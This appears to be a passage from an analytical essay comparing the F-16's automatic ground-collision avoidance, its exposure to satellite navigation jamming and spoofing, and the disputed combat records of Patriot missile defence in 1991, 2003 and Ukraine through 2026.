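In the best-known count, OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operations staff, estimated in September 2024 that spoofing had affected about 300 flights a day that January and about 1,500 a day by August, with 41,000 flights affected in the month to 15 August. The problem spread beyond the war zones of the Middle East and the Black Sea. Sweden's transport agency recorded 733 cases of satellite interference in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 55 in the whole of 2023. Both sets of figures count interference whatever its effect, so the number of false terrain warnings must be smaller, and it is much less certain.

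Pilots told OPSGROUP that false warnings continued long after they had left the affected area, and that some crews had come to ignore the warnings or switch them off. The same thing happened with the F-16's early warning systems, but here something outside the aircraft causes the false warnings. At cruising altitude, ignoring the warning is sensible. On a night descent among mountains, the crew may have no quick way to tell a false warning from a real one, and the standard response to "pull up" is to climb immediately, before checking whether the warning is real.

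Official guidance relies mostly on crews being prepared. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in a January 2024 safety alert, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a bulletin revised that July, both urge operators to prepare pilots for interference, cross-check position against other sources and report what happens. This is sound advice, but it makes the pilot responsible again for deciding whether to believe the warning, which an unconscious F-16 pilot can't do.

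The civil figures overstate the danger to an F-16 in one respect, because military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are much harder to imitate than civil ones. But encryption protects less against jamming, and an air force at war has to expect far more determined interference than airliners meet when flying near a war zone.

### Weakening protection without moving the terrain

Protection against terrain relies on an accurate position as well as an accurate map, and an enemy can attack the position by jamming or spoofing navigation signals. Jamming may make the position data so doubtful that the system stands down under its "do no harm" principle, so the enemy can remove the protection without having to create a particular error. Spoofing could cause unwanted recoveries until pilots turn the system off, or prevent a recovery that the aircraft needs.

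Interfering with navigation is a weaker attack than a missile because it endangers the aircraft only if the pilot also becomes disoriented, loses consciousness or flies too low. But combat makes all of these more likely, and so does the interference, when a pilot flying at night is trying to work out why the navigation has failed. Auto GCAS can therefore face an adversary even when its only job is to avoid the ground.

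### Navigation without satellites

The main answer to much of this is already on the aircraft. An inertial unit needs no outside signal once it has been aligned, so an enemy can't jam it. It also measures attitude, which the system most needs to recover in the right direction. But its position estimate drifts, typically by about 0.8 nautical miles an hour. If the drift were steady, the error would be about 8 meters after 20 seconds and would reach 90 meters, the spacing of points on a common terrain map, in under four minutes. After an hour it would be about 1,500 meters, enough to place the aircraft in the wrong valley on the map. The unit's height estimate drifts faster, so aircraft correct it with air pressure measurements.

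A radar altimeter can expose a false position, for example by reading 1,200 feet when the map and the navigation together imply 3,000 feet of clearance. But it can't detect terrain ahead, and it points away from the ground when the aircraft rolls far over or dives steeply. In the last seconds of the Michigan dive, an altimeter on the jet's belly would have pointed roughly at the horizon.

Terrain matching combines the two. The software compares a series of altimeter readings with the stored map and finds the place where the rises and dips fit, which corrects the inertial drift without satellites. It needs uneven ground, because many positions fit equally well where the height varies by less than the map's error of about 30 feet, and over the sea all of them do. An error in horizontal position matters least over flat ground, where the height is nearly the same everywhere. Problems arise where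 flat ground meets steep terrain, such as a plain that ends in a cliff, because the aircraft may have flown for many minutes without a correction before it needs an accurate one.

Together these methods protect against most effects of satellite interference. If the last terrain match was recent, inertial navigation alone can keep the position accurate through a 20-second dive, including the part when the altimeter is useless. If the monitor shuts off whenever satellite and inertial positions disagree, an enemy can disable it by interfering with satellite signals. It should therefore be able to reject the satellite position and continue on the inertial unit while the likely drift still fits inside the terrain buffer. With a horizontal allowance of 90 meters, it could continue for less than four minutes without a terrain match.

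## Air defence records against enemies who adapt

Nobody has published a record of an automatic system dodging real missiles. The closest long public record is that of the Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system that shoots missiles down. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and launchers for interceptor missiles. The Patriot is a useful comparison because it makes protective decisions within seconds, partly automatically, against people who are trying to defeat it. It isn't a runtime assurance system, because it doesn't supervise another controller and has no verified backup to fall back on. It has been used in several wars, and outsiders have argued at length over its results in the 1991 Gulf War, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the war in Ukraine.

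Like Auto GCAS, the Patriot depends on a prediction. Its computer tracks an incoming missile, extrapolates its path and calculates where an interceptor could meet it. Auto GCAS predicts the motion of its own aircraft, but the Patriot has to predict the motion of a missile that the enemy built and may be steering.

### The disputed count of 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. According to a former UN weapons inspector writing in The American Conservative, the US Army first claimed that Patriot missiles had succeeded 96 percent of the time. The Army then lowered its claim to about 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, and in April 1992 to about 70 and 40 percent.

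The Patriot project manager claimed success against 70 percent of all the Scuds. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that the two main documents behind the claim did not support it. A second GAO report with the same title, from September 1992, concluded that the Army had not collected the data needed to settle the matter. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued that Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads.

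Much of the spread comes from what each party counted:

| What counts as a success | Share of engagements | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead destroyed, weakened or pushed out of the defended area | About 59% | Army, revised |
| Warhead destroyed | 52% | Army, revised |
| Strong evidence of a kill, or weaker evidence such as a close pass on radar | About 25% | GAO |
| Strong evidence only, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud | About 9% | GAO |
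| Warhead destroyed, judged mainly from television video | None | Postol |

The Army's two figures differ by about three "mission kills", in which the warhead survived but missed the defended area or exploded with less than full force. Pushing a Scud a few kilometers off course is a success for a battery defending an airfield, but over a city the warhead may still land in another part of the city.

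A deeper problem was working out what would have happened without the Patriot. Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break apart as they fell, and some that no Patriot had engaged hit the ground as duds. A dud was therefore weak evidence of an interception, but it could be scored as a kill by the Army's reviewers, a small team drawn from the Patriot program office and related organizations. Investigators of F-16 saves face the same question, but they can use the aircraft's own flight data to answer it.

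Postol's evidence had weaknesses too. He relied heavily on 140 videos by television crews, and experts told GAO (1992) that the tapes lacked depth and clarity and were not a reliable way to count hits and misses. *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a defence of the Patriot, argues that the critics' criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of total failure. But a 1999 review by the physicist Jeremiah Sullivan and others found most of the technical objections to the videos inadequate. It also found an "absolute contradiction" between the Army's scores and those based on the videos, and said that the Army should have used the tapes. The true success rate was probably well below even the Army's revised claim, though the surviving evidence isn't enough to determine it.

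Iraq does not seem to have planned the break-ups, but they made the missiles hard to hit because the warhead was difficult to pick out from the debris and no longer followed a smooth path. The enemy had even less to do with one of the war's worst failures, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 25 February 1991. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a software timing error that grew the longer the battery ran. After more than 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 meters, so the radar searched in the wrong place. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy.

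### Friendly fire in 2003

The Patriot had improved a great deal by the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

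If all nine attempts succeeded, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate was above about 72 percent, and only against similar missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information, objected that Iraq fired slower and easier missiles than the Scuds of 1991. The board partly agrees, but adds that the task was made harder by the missiles' short range and by the coalition's wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons. The Patriots did not stop Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Chink in the Armor* summarizes the analyst Dennis Gormley's view that the United States had "only half a missile defense". An opponent reading about the war would have learned that low-flying cruise missiles could get past the Patriots.

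The Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three crew members. The system had classified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In addition, a US fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy air defence site. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly been tracking the fighter. Nobody died, but the incident shows how one protective system can trigger a response from another, even when both are on the same side.

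The board identified several causes. The electronic system for telling friends from enemies worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. The operating procedure was also "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

That degree of automation makes sense when missiles arrive in large numbers, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which the nine enemy missiles arrived. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about 0.005 percent of those sorties, but 18 percent of the 11 targets engaged. When real threats are that rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the system's actions wrong.

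A false recovery by Auto GCAS at a safe height is mostly a nuisance, but a Patriot that acts on a false identification is likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. That would probably have helped in 2003, but it takes seconds that a crew may not have in a heavy attack, so the best amount of oversight and control depends partly on what the enemy does next. An automatic escape system for aircraft has a milder version of this problem if it only maneuvers, but would have the full problem if it also returned fire.

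### Ukraine's interception rate

Ukraine has used Patriots since 2023, mainly against the ground-launched Iskander-M and the similar air-launched Kinzhal. On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September, although Russia had launched fewer. The Centre for Information Resilience in London had compiled the figures from Ukrainian Air Force data (The Moscow Times, 2025). Officials told the newspaper that Russian missiles had begun to dive steeply or swerve near their targets to avoid interceptors.

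The numbers behind the drop are hard to interpret, though it attracted wide attention as evidence that Russia had learned to beat the Patriot. OSW, a Polish research centre, points out that the numbers do not apply to the Patriot alone. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* adds that Ukraine doesn't publish how many interceptions it attempted. A missile that hits a town with no Patriot nearby lowers the rate as much as one that evades an interceptor.

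The results also vary more between attacks than the overall rate suggests. *Iskander*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses data compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. From September 2022 to 24 October 2025, Russia fired 939 Iskanders and Kinzhals and Ukraine intercepted 227, or 24 percent. But Ukraine intercepted none in 273 of the 345 attacks, and all or most in 18. From June to September 2025 it intercepted 67 of 179, and 52 of those 67 interceptions came in six engagements. RUSI's average for those four months is 37 percent, the same figure that the Financial Times gives for August alone. One or two good nights can therefore determine whether a month's rate looks like a recovery or a collapse.

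The fullest series for 2026 is the data analyst Marcus Welsch's monthly counts of attacks on civilian targets, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) in Germany. The later issues include *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI*, *Vol XVIII* and *Vol XIX*. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepted 29 out of 195 Russian ballistic missiles in July* (2026) reports the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's own total for July. For the autumn, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) combines the Air Force's interceptions with launches estimated by Frontline Data Lab, which works from open sources.

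| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not given | 37% | The Moscow Times |
| September 2025 | Not given | 6% | The Moscow Times |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 78 | 18% | RUSI |
| January 2026 | Not given | Nearly 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 118 | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| March 2026 | 42 | About 35% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
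| April 2026 | 48 | 17% | Welsch |
| May 2026 | 92 | 26% | Welsch |
| June 2026 | 94 | 41% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 123 | 28% | Welsch |
| July 2026 | 195 | 15% | Kyiv Independent |
| September to late November 2026 | About 331 | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The figures in the two July rows differ depending on who compiled them. *Air Force to restrict ballistic missile data in morning reports* (2026) quotes an Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, as saying that almost 200 missiles attacked "along a ballistic trajectory" that month. His category is probably wider than Welsch's, which would explain the larger number of launches. It doesn't explain why the ministry counts only 29 interceptions when 28 percent of Welsch's 123 launches is about 34.

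August is missing from the table because Ukraine stopped publishing the number of missiles launched. Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2026* (2026) dates the end of regular reporting to 11 August. Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that Ihnat linked the decision to a run of negative headlines and gave the example of an official message showing 28 ballistic missiles launched and none intercepted. Ukraine's Defense Ministry still announced successes, and its *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists eight Iskander-M and similar missiles shot down. A country under attack has good reasons to keep launch data from the enemy, but without it the public record includes the interceptions and omits the failures.

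### Why the rate fell

Changed flight paths are a plausible cause. Ihnat, quoted in *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Tyshchenko, 2025), said that the Patriot engages ballistic missiles automatically, and that missiles which swerve on approach make the meeting point harder to calculate. A steeper dive also leaves less time to intercept the missile. RUSI adds that the force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so at the same air density a missile flying 20 percent faster can turn with 44 percent more force. According to Missile Matters, Russia could change the flight paths through software alone.

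One reason for doubt is that these missiles could maneuver long before 2025, and the designers of the Patriot's interceptors expected them to. Another is that the PAC-3, the more advanced of Ukraine's two types of interceptor, has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander, according to RUSI. The older PAC-2, which explodes near its target instead of colliding with it, may be more vulnerable. RUSI also considers better decoys plausible because they would fit the reports of a software upgrade well, but it has no direct evidence of them.

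Larger, mixed attacks are another possible explanation for the 2025 drop. *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how Russia combines ballistic missiles with cruise missiles, drones and decoys, which forces defenders to ration interceptors. RUSI finds this explanation unconvincing because Ukraine had faced such attacks since the start of the war and seems to do better when Russia fires more Iskanders at once. That may only be because Russia aims its biggest salvos at cities like Kyiv, which have Patriots.

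The shortage of interceptors explains more of what happened in 2026. Missile Matters puts the PAC-3's reported success rate at 60 to 70 percent per shot before the 2025 drop. If the rate is 65 percent and shots are independent, two interceptors stop a missile 88 percent of the time, but a crew that is running short may be able to fire only one, or none. Welsch reports interception rates of 44, 17 and 0 percent in three major strikes between 15 June and 6 July 2026, and takes the sequence as a sign that stocks were running out. Russia is unlikely to have redesigned its missiles in those three weeks, and the war with Iran had already used up large numbers of American interceptors.

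President Zelenskyy said in October that Ukraine was receiving 12 Patriot interceptors a month and needed 150, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month* (2026). If each shot had a 65 percent chance of success, 12 interceptors would stop about eight missiles. Ukraine stopped eight in September, 11 in October and seven in November. The comparison is rough, since Ukraine may have had older stock and some deliveries were late, but the shortage could explain the 8 percent rate even if every interceptor worked as well as before. The autumn figures are therefore weak evidence on whether Russian missiles had become better at evading interceptors.

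The September 2025 drop in the interception rate is harder to explain by supply alone, because interceptors were already scarce in August. The rate had recovered to nearly 40 percent by January 2026, possibly after a delivery of PAC-3s, so if new flight paths did cause the drop, they did not defeat the Patriot permanently. Russia very probably changed how its missiles fly, but it is not known how many more hits this produced.

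### Both sides adapt

Russia's adaptation is clearer in where, when and how often it attacked. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2025), Russian forces were gathering information in 2025 on the positions and reload times of Ukrainian air defences. Welsch cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that since spring 2026 Russia had shifted production towards ballistic and cruise missiles to exploit the interceptor shortage. It had raised Iskander-M output to about 65 a month, partly by pausing production of the Kinzhal. Launches against civilian targets rose from 48 in April to 123 in July. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, estimates that Russia could fire up to 190 a month. An enemy who knows that the defence is nearly out of ammunition can exploit this by firing more missiles, without needing ones that can outmanoeuvre an interceptor.

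Defenders adapt as well. The Patriot of 2003 was much better than that of 1991, partly because engineers had studied its failures. Missile Matters expects Western manufacturers to mine the data from Ukraine as Russia does. Welsch reports that Ukrainian electronic jamming has made Kinzhals miss their targets by a wide margin.

Ukraine also attacks the launchers. *Short on interceptors, Ukraine goes after the launchers* (Zoria, 2026) reports that, according to the defence minister, Ukraine had hit eight Russian ballistic missile systems since September, destroying three, and Moscow had to rework its planned barrages. The minister was asking partners for more interceptors at the time. The low interception rates of October and November don't show whether the strikes reduced the number of launches.

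Adaptation can therefore favour either side, which is more hopeful than if every defence became less effective over time. Whichever side it favours, an old success rate against an enemy is a poor forecast, unlike one measured against terrain, which does not adapt.

### Patriot interceptions and terrain saves

The dispute over whether the F-22 has one save or three looks small beside the one over the Gulf War, where claims of successful interceptions ranged from none to nearly all. A terrain recovery also uses up nothing that the next one needs, so Auto GCAS would be as capable after a hundred dives in a month as before, whereas a crew can fire each interceptor only once. An aircraft that dodges a missile has a similar problem over a shorter time, because a hard escape uses up speed and height that the aircraft may need to dodge the next one.

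The comparison is unfair to an aircraft's escape system in some ways, so an 8 percent interception rate doesn't predict how often an aircraft would escape. A Patriot battery protects a fixed area, and Russia can attack a city that has none, whereas an aircraft carries its protection with it. Many of the missiles in the Ukrainian totals reached their targets without anyone trying to stop them. An interceptor also has to hit a very fast missile, while an aircraft only has to make the missile miss.

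The Iskander's success at evading Patriot might encourage people who want to build automatic escapes for aircraft, but it may not carry over to them. The Iskander is a small, fast machine with nobody aboard, and it has to survive for only a few seconds near its target. Russia could also lose missiles while it tried different dives over several months and kept those that worked. An air force that refined its escape maneuvers in the same way would lose an aircraft, and perhaps its crew, each time one failed.
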